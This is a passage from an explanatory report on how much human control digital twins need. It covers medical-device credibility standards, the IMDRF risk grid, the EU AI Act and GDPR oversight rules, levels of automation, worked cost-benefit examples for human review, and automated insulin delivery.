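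A team that cannot meet its goals can also redefine the context of use, according to slides on the standard from the US National Institute of Biomedical Imaging and Bioengineering (NIBIB). This changes the risk and therefore the amount of proof needed. In the hospital, the team could bring in the technician instead of relying on the twin alone.

The technician's measurement lowers the model's influence because it is separate evidence, but it doesn't change the consequence of a wrong answer. *Fluid-structure interaction simulation of mechanical aortic valves*, a review of heart-valve models, also states that a model's role affects its influence but not the consequence. If the technician only read the twin's screen and pressed "approve", the influence would remain high. An autonomous twin has high influence unless an independent device can block its actions.

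Park and Lee (2026), in *Risk-informed credibility goals for finite element simulation of rib bone plates*, apply the ratings to two uses of the same model of a titanium plate that surgeons use to fix broken ribs. In one, the manufacturer changes the number of screw holes and relies on the model alone to show that the plate is still strong enough. In the other, it introduces plates in new curved shapes and tests them physically as well as using the model.

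| | Changing the number of holes | Adding curved shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Role of the model | The only evidence | Supplements physical tests |
| Influence | High | Medium |
| Consequence of a wrong decision | Medium: injury or another operation | Medium |
| Model risk | High-Medium | Medium |
| Largest acceptable difference from tests | Under 5%, taking uncertainty into account | Under 10% |

The standard also divides credibility into smaller factors, such as the number of samples and the quality of the measurements. Park and Lee graded 23 of them, on scales with two to four levels. They bent five real plates in a test rig and discarded one result because the plate slipped. On five measures of strength and stiffness, the model's results differed from the average of the other four plates by 2.2% to 4.7%, so it passed the stricter limit. The model also predicted that changing the number of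 holes would alter performance by less than 0.2%, but nobody bent a plate with the new number of holes to check this.

The method also leaves room for judgement. For two of the five measures, the model's error was larger than the uncertainty in the comparison could explain, but Park and Lee accepted the model because the errors were below 5%. They tested one loading condition, the lowest grade for that factor. They also ran the more demanding checks for both uses, so the study shows a difference in pass marks more than in effort.

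V&V 40 fits digital twins imperfectly because a twin's model keeps changing after approval, unlike a bone plate's. *Credibility Evidence for Computational Patient Models* brings it closer to twins by applying it to simulated patients, on which developers test critical-care devices that measure a patient's condition and adjust treatment automatically. The US Food and Drug Administration's own version, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023), covers only models built on physics or known mechanisms. The diabetes study's glucose-forecasting neural networks, which learned from patients' records, would fall outside it.

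Medical twins seldom come with this kind of proof. *A scoping review of human digital twins in healthcare applications* searched the body of 149 papers for "VVUQ", the abbreviation for verification, validation and uncertainty quantification, and found it in two. *Healthcare Digital Twins Across Scales*, a review of the field, cites this count. Some of the other 147 studies may have tested their models without using the abbreviation, so the count probably overstates how often testing is neglected.

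V&V 40 requires more evidence for a model as the risk rises, but it doesn't require more human control. Evidence and human control are partly interchangeable, since the model needs less evidence when a person brings independent evidence.

### The regulators' grid for medical software

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, uses two similar factors to rate software that has a medical purpose of its own and is not part of a physical device. *Credibility Assessment of the Patient-Specific Modeling of the Aneurysmal Ascending Thoracic Aorta* classifies patient twins that support clinical decisions as software of this kind. The IMDRF (2014) framework works in three steps.

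The developer first rates the patient's condition. It is critical if accurate and timely treatment is vital to prevent death or lasting disability, serious if the danger is smaller or less immediate, and otherwise non-serious. The developer then identifies the role of the software's output. The output may inform a clinician about options, drive the choice of the next test or treatment, or directly treat or diagnose, which means that someone or something acts on it straight away. The last step is to look up the category in a grid, which the FDA reproduces:

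| Patient's condition | Treats or diagnoses | Drives clinical management | Informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

Category IV has the greatest potential impact on patients and category I the least. For a patient with a life-threatening rhythm disorder, the same heart model could fall into any of three categories, depending on how its output is used. A twin that lists the available treatments for a cardiologist is in category II. It moves to category III if it narrows down the next treatment, and to category IV if a device delivers the treatment it selects.

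The categories carry no legal duties by themselves; each country decides which duties to attach. The EU's medical device regulation of 2017 has a similar scale. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment starts in class IIa. It rises to class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration or lead to surgery, and to class III if it could cause death or irreversible deterioration. Manufacturers can generally certify class I software themselves. An independent body has to assess software in class IIa or above, and class III devices normally need a clinical investigation on patients.

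The grid covers less than the hospital table because it leaves out the number of patients and how soon a mistake would show. Its top column also groups software that operates a pump with software whose output a doctor acts on immediately. Adding a doctor's approval therefore doesn't change the category if the output's role stays the same.

Regulators have since moved on from a simple grid. The law firm DLA Piper (2024) reported that a February 2024 draft extended the approach to more kinds of healthcare software and assessed risk differently. Under the final document, IMDRF (2025), developers describe the software's features and then link them to specific hazards. This takes more work than looking up a category, but it could reveal dangers that the two factors miss.

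### The Bath brief on buildings and infrastructure

Buildings have no equivalent of the medical grid. In November 2026 the University of Bath's Institute for Policy Research published *Who is accountable when a digital twin gets it wrong?*, a brief based on an event for experts from universities, industry and government. According to the university's announcement, *New Institute for Policy Research policy brief calls for stronger safeguards* (2026), the brief calls for government and standards bodies to set minimum requirements for data and clarify who is accountable, with the strictest rules where wrong outputs could cost lives, cut essential services or destroy irreplaceable heritage.

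That list covers three of the five factors: severity (lives), the number of people affected (essential services) and irreversibility (heritage). Including heritage makes sense because a scale that counts only injuries would give the split panel painting the lowest rating.

The brief also recommends that owners keep clear responsibility for safety-critical decisions and regularly check their models against the real building or structure. An owner can be responsible without approving each action, as when a hospital's generator sequence runs in seconds without anyone's consent. Who should take the blame after an accident is a separate matter. The experts named poor data, unchecked models, overreliance on automated output and lack of skills as the main risks. These are views from one event and don't show how often each problem occurs.

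Someone would still have to turn the principle into thresholds. The trade association techUK makes a related request in *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure*, asking the UK government to work with industry and regulators on criteria for when AI-supported decisions in energy, water, transport and similar services need extra safeguards.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act goes further than the medical schemes by linking risk directly to human control. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which includes the amendments of July 2026, applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. It requires that people be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use. The oversight must be in proportion to the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use.

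The provider, usually the company that develops the system, can build the oversight measures into it. It can also specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The people in charge of oversight must be able to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected results;
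- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

At a water company, for example, an operator would need to know that the twin has no data from droughts, recognise a strange pressure forecast, and be able to shut the twin down without interrupting the water supply. Shutting it down safely requires a fallback, such as local controllers that hold the pressure steady.

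Nothing on this list requires a person to approve each action. A human on the loop, who watches and can intervene, may satisfy Article 14 if that level of oversight is proportionate to the risk. The article gives no scale for deciding what is proportionate, so a provider has to justify its own choice.

Article 14 sets a minimum number of reviewers for one kind of system, which identifies people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. These two people may work for different organisations, and one may be the system's operator. The Act's reason, quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, is that a false match can have serious consequences for the person concerned. An airport's twin could fall under this rule if it recognised passengers' faces to follow them through the terminal, but not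 if it only counted passengers.

EU or national law can waive the second check as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum. A false match in these areas can deprive someone of their liberty, so the exception covers some of the highest-stakes uses.

*EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reports that a named overseer also needs AI literacy, training and authority, and that oversight cannot address every risk. There is no settled way for an inspector to check this. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes options ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether the oversight works.

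### When a twin counts as high-risk

The Act has no category for digital twins. A twin first has to count as an AI system, which roughly means that it infers from its inputs how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions. Software that only follows rules written by people does not qualify. A twin that qualifies can become high-risk in two ways.

One way an AI system can be high-risk is by being a product, or the safety component of a product, that needs an independent assessment under certain EU product laws. Medical devices are among these products, so a patient twin with AI that recommends treatment will usually be high-risk.

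The other route is the list of uses in the Act's Annex III, which includes education, employment, credit scoring and law enforcement. For infrastructure, the list covers AI used as a safety component in managing critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. A listed system does not count as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does a narrow preparatory task. This exception does not apply to systems that profile people.

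Whether a twin is high-risk depends largely on the meaning of "safety component". The recitals to the 2024 Act, which explain its purpose, describe components that protect infrastructure or people but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function, such as systems that monitor water pressure. On that reading, a twin that monitors a water main for dangerous pressure is high-risk, while one that runs the pumps every day to save electricity may not be. But the Act's general definition in 2024 also included components whose failure endangers people or property, and the pump twin could fit that. A company with such a twin would need legal advice.

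The hospital's four decisions show that the legal classes and the stakes do not match up well:

- *Lighting* is not on the list.
- *Cleaning* could be on it for a reason that has nothing to do with infection. Annex III includes systems that assign tasks to workers according to their behaviour or personal traits, so a twin that gave the hardest wards to the fastest cleaners might qualify.
- *Theatre ventilation* has high stakes, but the list does not mention it and building ventilation is not normally a medical device.
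- *Emergency power* has the highest stakes of the four, and it is open to argument whether a hospital's own generators belong to the "supply" of electricity.

Few companies have to settle these questions yet. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force six days earlier and postponed them. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including critical infrastructure, as the National Law Review reports. For AI embedded in products such as medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a federation of leasing companies. Article 14 still describes what a twin's designers should prepare for.

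### Decisions about people: Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that a machine makes alone if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. This right would clearly apply if an insurer used a digital twin of a customer to refuse her a policy without human involvement.

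An automated decision is exempt if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent. If the decision relies on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for a human to intervene, give her own view and contest the decision. Organisations can use health data for such decisions only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. An insulin twin that doses a patient automatically would normally need her explicit consent.

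Adding a token human reviewer does not avoid Article 22. European data protection authorities expect the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice applied the article to a credit-scoring company, SCHUFA, although banks made the final decisions about loans. The score counted as an automated decision if a bank relied on it heavily. A twin that formally only advises could fall under Article 22 in the same way. The reasoning is similar to that of V&V 40, where a model's influence depends on what other evidence people use in practice.

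Unlike the AI Act, which gives tools to the people who run the system, Article 22 gives rights to the person whom the decision affects. Consent can make a fully automated decision lawful under Article 22, but it does not remove the duties that Article 14 of the AI Act sets for high-risk systems.

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but relaxed this part of it in 2025. Organisations may now make more kinds of significant decisions automatically, with safeguards, although the limits on health data remain. Parliament has begun to consider a bill that would add a rule on digital twins of people, according to the law firm TLT (2026). Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons technology committee, wants to prevent companies from modelling their users without explicit consent. In LBC's *Tech companies should be banned from creating digital versions of users*, she argues that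 the GDPR governs how companies collect and store data but not how they model someone's personality and likely behaviour. Her claim is slightly overstated because the GDPR does regulate profiling, but Article 22 applies only when a significant decision follows.

### Twins outside these rules

Many twins fall outside all of these rules. The school's heating twin makes no decisions about individuals, has no medical purpose and is not part of a public heating supply. Weather models and most factory twins that schedule maintenance are in a similar position, unless they act as a safety component or assess workers. The AI Act also exempts systems that exist only for scientific research and those that serve only military, defence or national security purposes. A twin that runs entirely on rules written by engineers falls outside the Act even if its actions are dangerous.

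Other laws still apply to these twins, including those on workplace safety, buildings and negligence. The gap matters most for twins like the one that controls the operating-theatre ventilation. If it cut the airflow during surgery and patients became infected, the hospital could face claims and an investigation, but neither Article 14 nor Article 22 would have required anyone to watch it.

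## Choosing the level of human control

A hospital that has rated its digital twin's decisions still has to choose a level of human control for each one, because the stakes and the law don't fully determine what a person should do.

### Five levels of control

For the ventilation of an operating theatre, the options run from most human control to least:

1. *Acting on advice.* The twin recommends halving the airflow in an empty theatre, and an engineer turns it down herself if she agrees.
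2. *Approving each action.* The twin prepares the change and makes it once the engineer presses "approve".
3. *Vetoing within a set time.* The twin announces the change and makes it after ten minutes unless the engineer cancels it.
4. *Setting operating limits and watching.* The engineer sets a minimum airflow in advance. The twin makes changes above that minimum while she watches a display and can stop it.
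5. *Auditing afterwards.* The twin makes changes unobserved, and the engineer goes through the records every month.

A person is in the loop when the twin only gives advice or needs approval to act. They are on the loop when they can veto an action or are watching a display, and out of the loop when they only audit an action after it is over. A hospital can also combine levels, for example by auditing changes that an engineer has approved.

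Approval and a veto look similar, but they differ when the engineer doesn't answer, perhaps because she is dealing with a flood in the basement. If the twin needs her approval, the airflow stays as it is. If she only has a veto, the airflow drops. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, a handbook chapter on systems that shift control between people and computers, draws a line at the same point. He uses a ten-level scale that goes back to Sheridan and Verplank in 1978, and he treats the human as the final authority only up to level 5, which is approval. The five options fit onto that scale roughly as follows:

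| Level of control | Place on the ten-level scale | If the person does not respond |
|---|---|---|
| No twin | 1: the computer gives no help | Nothing changes |
| Acting on advice | 2 to 4: it lists all the options, narrows them to a few, or suggests one | Nothing changes |
| Approving each action | 5: it acts if the person approves | Nothing changes |
| Vetoing within a set time | 6: it acts unless the person objects in time | The action goes ahead |
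| Setting limits and watching | 7: it acts, then always informs the person | The action continues |
| Auditing afterwards | 8: it acts, and informs the person only on request | The action stands |
| None | 9 and 10: it decides whether to inform anyone, or ignores people altogether | The action stands |

A sensible design defaults to the safer outcome when the person does not respond. Cutting a theatre's airflow should therefore need approval, but raising it could go ahead unless someone vetoes it, because too much air mostly wastes energy. Sometimes it is safer for the computer to act. Inagaki describes a combat aircraft system that warns the pilot to pull up when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, and takes over the controls if the pilot does not respond.

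Approval is also more useful if the person can see something missing from the twin's model. Yigitbas, Karakaya and colleagues (2021), in *Enhancing Human-in-the-Loop Adaptive Systems through Digital Twins and VR Interfaces*, built a twin of a small robot arm that moves and stacks cubes. Users wearing a virtual-reality headset can drag the virtual arm along the whole path and send the recording to the real robot, or they can place virtual cubes where the real ones should end up and let software plan the moves. In the second case, the virtual arm demonstrates the plan, and the real arm follows it only after the user approves. The headset also shows users live video of the real scene, so they can see any objects that the recognition software does not recognize. Yigitbas and colleagues note that nobody has yet established which degree of human intervention gives the best performance.

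### A level for each stage of the task

A decision often needs different levels of human control at different stages. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits a task into four stages, each with its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing the action. Agrawal and colleagues' four roles for digital twins divide the work in nearly the same way. In the operating theatre, the twin could measure and forecast without help, suggest a setting for the engineer to accept or change, and then adjust the fans itself.

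Parasuraman and colleagues choose the levels of automation mainly by their effects on people's mental workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and skills. Their secondary criteria are the automation's reliability, the risks of a wrong outcome and how easily the system fits in with others. This order follows from their view that automation changes people's work rather than simply replacing it. An engineer who has approved the twin's settings for five years may no longer know how to set the airflow by hand, and the hospital will only find out when the twin breaks down.

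According to Inagaki, a committee of the US National Research Council wanted machines to gather and analyze most of the information in future air traffic control, as radar and weather systems already did. It wanted human controllers to make the decisions, with the help of a few decision aids. The recommendations that Inagaki reproduces from Parasuraman and colleagues allow highly automated decisions for low-risk functions and call for less automation in high-risk ones. This is an early form of the principle that human control should increase with the stakes, though it still leaves the measurements behind high-stakes decisions to machines.

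High stakes can even be a reason to automate one stage further. In 1995 a Boeing 757 crashed near Cali, Colombia, although its pilots had responded immediately to the ground-collision warning. They had forgotten to retract the speed brake, which they had extended to descend. Inagaki argues that a mechanism that automatically retracted the brake at full thrust could have prevented the crash. The pilots would still have made the decision to climb.

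Experiments offer only limited help in choosing a level. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* found that people controlling a changing process benefited most when the machine carried out the actions. When the automation failed, however, people recovered less well if it had been carrying out the actions for them. Inagaki describes a computer simulation of a ruptured steam generator tube at a nuclear power station. The simulated operators finished soonest, on average, when they had a veto, but their mental workload was lowest when the automation acted first and informed them afterwards. Requiring approval for each action was best on neither measure. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with a fellow researcher that models based on levels of automation may not describe how operators behave in real complex systems. The scale is therefore more useful for listing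 the options than for predicting which will work best.

### When review pays

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, offer a way to calculate whether to use a person or a machine for one kind of task, detecting a failure. They compare the expected value of each option, which is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The calculation requires estimates of how often the person and the machine each miss a failure or raise a false alarm, how often failures happen, and the value of right and wrong decisions.

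Suppose, with invented numbers, that a theatre's ventilation fails on one night in 1,000. An automatic detector misses 1% of failures and raises a false alarm on 5% of the other nights. A technician misses 20% of failures but raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the other nights. A missed failure costs £100,000 and a false alarm £1,000. The detector's errors then cost about £51 a night on average, nearly all of it from false alarms, and the technician's cost about £21. Before counting wages and equipment, the technician is the better choice, although he misses 20 times as many failures. If the ventilation failed on one night in 20, the detector would be the better choice, because its errors would cost about £98 a night and the technician's about £1,000.

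Similar reasoning can show when a person should review a twin's actions before they happen. The following rule is a simplified illustration and does not come from Sheridan and Parasuraman. Review pays when

p·c·L > (1 − p)·f·B + R + D

where

- p is the share of the twin's actions that are wrong;
- c is the catch rate, the share of those wrong actions that the reviewer stops;
- L is the loss from a wrong action;
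- f is the share of right actions that the reviewer wrongly blocks;
- B is the loss from each such block;
- R is the cost of one review;
- D is the cost of the delay.

The left side is the average loss that a review prevents, and the right side is what the review costs.

In a hypothetical factory, bacteria produce a drug in fermentation tanks and a digital twin adjusts the temperature. One adjustment in 100 is wrong and ruins the batch (p = 0.01). An engineer who reviews the adjustments catches 60% of the wrong ones (c = 0.6) but also blocks 5% of the right ones (f = 0.05), and each wrongly blocked adjustment costs £2,000 in lost output. Each review takes £50 of her time, and waiting for it costs nothing. Wrong blocks add an average of 0.99 × 0.05 × £2,000 = £99, which brings the cost of a review to £149. A review prevents an average loss of 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.6% of the batch's value, so it pays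 for itself on batches worth more than about £24,800. It prevents an average loss of £3,000 on a £500,000 production batch, but only £30 on a £5,000 test batch.

The engineer can also be too strict or too lenient. If she blocked anything that looked slightly odd, she might catch 80% of the wrong adjustments but also block 20% of the right ones, and the cost of a review would rise to £446. This would increase the net benefit from £2,851 to £3,554 for the £500,000 batch, but turn a net benefit of £151 into a loss of £46 for a £50,000 batch. A factory therefore has to tell its reviewers how much each batch is worth as well as what to look for.

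The same rule applies to automatic checks. Suppose a second thermometer costs £1 per adjustment and stops half of the wrong adjustments and 1% of the right ones. It saves more than it costs for any batch worth more than about £4,200. Only about half as many wrong adjustments then reach the engineer, so even if she still catches 60% of them, her review saves more than it costs only for batches worth more than about £49,000. It is therefore best to install the cheap automatic checks first and then work out whether a person's review is still worth its cost.

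### When waiting is expensive

So far, the bacteria could wait for the engineer's review. If the delay from each review instead causes £10,000 of damage, reviewing the £500,000 batch costs £10,149 to save £3,000. A more valuable batch could still justify the wait if the damage stayed at £10,000. But if the delay spoils 2% of the tank's contents, the damage rises with the value of the batch.

| Value of the batch | Cost of delay | Average loss prevented | Total cost of a review | Does review pay? |
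|---|---|---|---|---|
| £5,000 | None | £30 | £149 | No |
| £500,000 | None | £3,000 | £149 | Yes |
| £500,000 | £10,000 | £3,000 | £10,149 | No |
| £2,000,000 | £10,000 | £12,000 | £10,149 | Yes |
| £2,000,000 | 2% of its value, £40,000 | £12,000 | £40,149 | No |

If the delay costs a fixed share of L, a review is never worthwhile once that share reaches p·c, which is 0.6% here. The delay then costs at least as much as the review is expected to save, however valuable the batch. In this factory, higher stakes favour review only if each extra £1,000 at stake adds less than £6 to the cost of delay.

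Urgent decisions are an important exception to the principle that human control should grow with the stakes, at least if control means approving each action. A decision can have very high stakes precisely because every minute counts, as when a hospital chooses which circuits get emergency power first.

When approval is too slow, a lower level of control may still be worthwhile. The next table uses the £500,000 batch and invented figures for each level. With a 15-minute veto, the engineer sometimes responds too late, so she catches fewer errors, but the wait does much less damage. If she only watches the twin and can stop it, there is no wait, but she saves the batch less often because the wrong adjustment has already begun.

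| Level of control | Catch rate | Right actions blocked or stopped | Cost of delay | Average loss prevented | Total cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | 60% | 5% | £10,000 | £3,000 | £10,149 | −£7,149 |
| Veto within 15 minutes | 40% | 3% | £500 | £2,000 | £609 | £1,391 |
| Watching with a stop button | 20% | 1% | None | £1,000 | £70 | £930 |

The veto is the best option with these numbers, and watching would be best if the 15-minute wait cost £1,000 instead of £500. The calculation includes no benefit from an audit because an audit cannot save today's batch. However, an audit can find a fault that would otherwise ruin batches next month.

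The harm from delay can also change during a single decision. Inagaki analysed what should happen when an alarm indicates an engine failure as an aircraft accelerates for take-off. The pilot should brake below a certain speed, but above it the aircraft should take off and then make an emergency landing. The pilot has only a second or two to decide, and the alarm may be false. Inagaki compared the expected losses and concluded that the pilot should have authority while the aircraft is still far below that speed. The computer should have authority close to that speed if the pilot might hesitate. Between these two ranges, the better choice depends on the circumstances.

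### Unknown error rates, catastrophes and other people's losses

The rule depends on accurate estimates, and p is often unknown. For the £500,000 batch, if delay costs nothing, review is worth its cost as long as the twin is wrong more than about once in 2,000 adjustments. To be reasonably sure that the error rate is lower than that, the factory would need about 6,000 consecutive adjustments without a mistake, because a twin with an error rate of 1 in 2,000 would still have a 5% chance of achieving this. At one adjustment a day, this would take about 16 years, and the result would hold only if the twin, the tanks and the bacteria had stayed the same. A good record alone therefore rarely justifies dropping review when stakes are high and actions are infrequent. The catch rate is easier to measure, because the factory can test its reviewers with deliberate mistakes.

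An average can also understate how much a catastrophe would matter to a company. Suppose a review costs £1,500 in all and removes a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing £10 million. The average saving is £1,000, so under the rule the company would skip the review. Yet a company that would go bankrupt if it lost £10 million might sensibly pay for it, just as homeowners buy fire insurance although the premiums exceed their average losses. Sheridan and Parasuraman also discuss criteria other than expected value. The company could set a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe and choose the cheapest level of control that keeps the risk within that limit.

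The calculation also depends on whose losses count. Suppose a wrong ventilation setting in a hospital causes an infection that costs the hospital £20,000 and the patient £400,000 in pain and lost earnings. If the other numbers are the same as in the factory example, review is worth its cost when an error would lose more than £24,800. A hospital that counts only its own loss will decide against review, although the total loss is £420,000. The owner of a twin should not be the only one to choose the value of L, because the hospital saves money on engineers by leaving most of the risk with the patient. Some losses, such as a death or a ruined medieval painting, are also hard to express in pounds.

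The calculation is still useful because an organisation has to state what it expects a reviewer to catch and what losses a delay would cause, and others can then challenge those figures.

### Asking only when the twin is uncertain

An engineer who has to approve every action wastes much of their time on actions that are obviously fine. The factory could instead let the twin act by itself when its calculated uncertainty is below a threshold, and require the engineer's approval otherwise.

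If the uncertainty figure is informative, this works well. Suppose it flags 90% of the factory twin's wrong adjustments and 10% of the right ones. The engineer then sees about one adjustment in nine, but those include most of the mistakes. Assuming again that delay costs nothing and that she catches 60% of the errors she sees, the rule gives a different result for each group:

| Adjustments | Share of the total | Share that are wrong | Review pays for batches above |
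|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 1% | £24,800 |
| Flagged as uncertain | 10.8% | 8.3% | £2,800 |
| Not flagged | 89.2% | 0.11% | £223,000 |

The engineer should review only the flagged adjustments for a £100,000 batch, but she should still review every adjustment for a £500,000 batch, because the few mistakes the flag misses cost more than her time.

However, a drifted twin can be wrong while reporting low uncertainty. Suppose it now flags only 10% of the wrong adjustments and 10% of the right ones. The engineer then never sees 90% of the wrong adjustments. Almost all the adjustments she does see are right, so the twin seems reliable to her.

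Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins*, explain why the uncertainty figure may be wrong even before any drift. A twin's predictions are subject to two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in the model, which more data can reduce. Aleatoric uncertainty is variation in the physical counterpart itself, such as bacteria that grow at different speeds in identical tanks. One common method trains several neural networks and measures how much their predictions differ, which mainly captures epistemic uncertainty. The networks could give similar predictions for the average yield of a tank whose actual yield varies a great deal. The estimate also depends on technical choices such as the design of the network, so a range meant to contain 90% of outcomes may contain far fewer.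 Chen and colleagues add that summing separate estimates of the two kinds does not generally solve the problem.

A method called conformal prediction corrects the ranges using the twin's past errors. In a simple version, the factory takes 99 past forecasts not used to train the model and sorts their errors from smallest to largest. If the 90th error is 0.8°C, the twin reports its next forecast with a range of plus or minus 0.8°C. The next error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the sorted list, so it has at least a 90% chance of being 0.8°C or less.

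The guarantee does not depend on how the model works, but it does require exchangeability, meaning that the old and new cases must be as alike as if they had been shuffled together. Drift breaks this condition. The guarantee also holds only on average across all cases. The ranges could be right 95% of the time on the nine days in ten when conditions are ordinary, but only 45% of the time on the unusual days, when the engineer is most needed, and the average would still be 90%.

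A separate alarm for drift helps, but Chen and colleagues point out that an alarm based on forecasting errors may react only after the system has changed, and that the true outcomes may arrive late or never. If the factory measures the yield only when it empties a tank, the twin can make dozens of adjustments before anyone can tell that its forecasts were wrong. Researchers also have not agreed on a threshold for "good enough". A model's average forecasting error may be a poor guide to how well the whole system performs, and a threshold that works now may stop working after an update. Chen and colleagues recommend combining several indirect signs of trouble to decide when a twin should operate more conservatively, collect more data or have its model revalidated.

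Some triggers do not depend on the twin's confidence. Inagaki describes strategies that change the level of control when a given event occurs. Aegis, a defence system for warships, can run under full manual control, prepare a weapon automatically but leave the fire button to an operator, or defend the ship without human intervention. A hospital could require approval for every airflow change while a patient is in the theatre. This rule would work even if the twin's model had drifted badly, provided that the information about the patient came from outside the twin, such as from a switch that the surgical team operates.

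How often a twin flags decisions for human review also matters. According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, frequent false alarms can lead people to ignore an automated warning, and the problem is worse when real hazards are rare. In the factory example, even with an informative flag, 11 of every 12 adjustments the engineer reviews are fine. If the factory lowers the flagging threshold to catch more mistakes, that proportion will normally rise, and she may start approving everything.

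Control can also pass back and forth too quickly. Inagaki cites an experiment in which people tracked a target while control alternated between them and a machine every 15, 30 or 60 seconds, and they performed worse when the cycles were very short. A twin could cause the same problem if its uncertainty hovers around a single threshold for handing over control. Its designers can set two thresholds, so that the factory's twin hands over to the engineer when its forecast range exceeds 2°C and takes over again only when the range falls below 1°C. They can also have the twin act more cautiously when it is uncertain, without calling anyone. In a metal-printing system that Chen and colleagues describe, the model predicts a low, middle and high value for the depth of the molten metal, and the controller chooses settings that keep the predicted range within its limits. This spares the operator constant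 questions, but it still relies on the model's estimate of its own error.

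## Decisions too fast for a person to approve

In the factory example, approval is no longer worthwhile once the delay does as much damage as the review is expected to prevent. For someone with type 1 diabetes, a 20-minute delay can be too long, so automated insulin pumps adjust the dose without approval, although a large enough overdose can kill. The Maeslant storm-surge barrier near Rotterdam also closes without anyone's approval. A closure takes hours, so there would be time to get approval, but the barrier's designers thought that involving a person would make it less reliable.

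### A new dose every five minutes

In automated insulin delivery, a sensor under the skin measures glucose, usually every five minutes. An algorithm calculates how much insulin the wearer needs, and a pump delivers it through a thin tube. The sensor then measures the effect, and the cycle repeats. *CDT Researchers Find the Future of Diabetes Management Isn’t Automation* (2026), from the University of Virginia's Center for Diabetes Technology, reports that more than 1.4 million people use such sensors and delivery systems.

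Control-IQ, a widely used algorithm from the pump maker Tandem, forecasts glucose 30 minutes ahead. It reduces or stops the steady background flow of insulin when the forecast is low. When the forecast is high, it increases the flow and can add a correction dose, at most once an hour.

Suppose a wearer's glucose is 110 milligrams per decilitre at 2:00 in the morning and is falling by 2 every minute. By 2:20 it will reach 70, the bottom of the target range. Control-IQ would forecast 50 for 2:30 and stop the insulin at once. It has to act early because the insulin already under her skin will keep working for hours. If she had to approve the change, an alarm would have to wake her, and she would have to understand the request while half asleep. She would also get 288 such requests a day, which at 30 seconds each would take nearly two and a half hours.

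Most systems on sale are digital twins only in a loose sense. Kovatchev and colleagues point out that most of these algorithms do not adapt as the wearer's body changes. Such an algorithm is autonomous, but its model is closer to a general model of diabetes with a few personal settings than to a twin of one patient.

### What the wearer still does

The wearer counts the carbohydrates in a meal and enters them before eating, because food raises glucose faster than injected insulin lowers it. She and her doctor choose the settings, such as how much insulin she needs for each gram of carbohydrate. She also replaces the sensor and the tubing every few days, responds to alarms, and can switch the automation off and dose by hand.

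Engineers call this a hybrid closed loop. In a full closed loop, the wearer does not announce meals, and the algorithm must detect them from the rise in glucose. A trial listing on TrialX describes a University of Virginia algorithm that can run either way, or can try to anticipate meals. According to a project summary from Breakthrough T1D, a diabetes research charity, fully closed loops lose the benefit of the user's knowledge and experience and perform worse than hybrid ones.

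The wearer is useful here because she knows about the pizza before it affects the sensor's reading, but asking her to approve a dose based on that reading would usually add nothing.

### A twin for the settings

Kovatchev, Colmegna and colleagues (2025), in *Human-machine co-adaptation to automated insulin delivery*, tested a digital twin that worked on the pump's settings, while the pump controlled individual doses. Seventy-two people with type 1 diabetes completed the six-month trial. A cloud application used the pump's data to match each person to a twin, and every two weeks the software looked for better settings. Participants could also replay "what if" scenarios on their own twins. For example, they could test a change in how much insulin the pump releases overnight before trying it in real life (University of Virginia, 2025).

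The twin only gave advice and suggested changes to the settings, according to the University of Virginia's consent form, *Adaptive Behavioral Control (ABC) in a Closed-Loop System* (2024). Over 16 weeks with the twin, a participant could expect about eight rounds of suggestions, few enough for a person to consider, while the pump's algorithm went through about 32,000 five-minute cycles. The suggestions also need that scrutiny, because a model that gets the effect of insulin wrong, as some of the models tested by Ibrahim and colleagues did, could recommend a harmful setting that the pump would then apply day and night.

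With the twin, participants' glucose stayed within the target range 77% of the time, up from 72%, which is an extra 72 minutes a day. Their HbA1c, a blood measure that reflects average glucose over the previous two to three months, fell from 6.8% to 6.6%. Both improvements are modest, but the participants already used automated delivery and were doing fairly well before the trial.

No separate group went without the twin for the whole trial. Everyone went through the same three periods, and the two groups differed only in the order. A copy of the trial's registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Adaptive Biobehavioral Control (ABC) in a Closed-Loop System (ABC-WIT)*, gives the plan:

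| Period | Length | What participants used |
|---|---|---|
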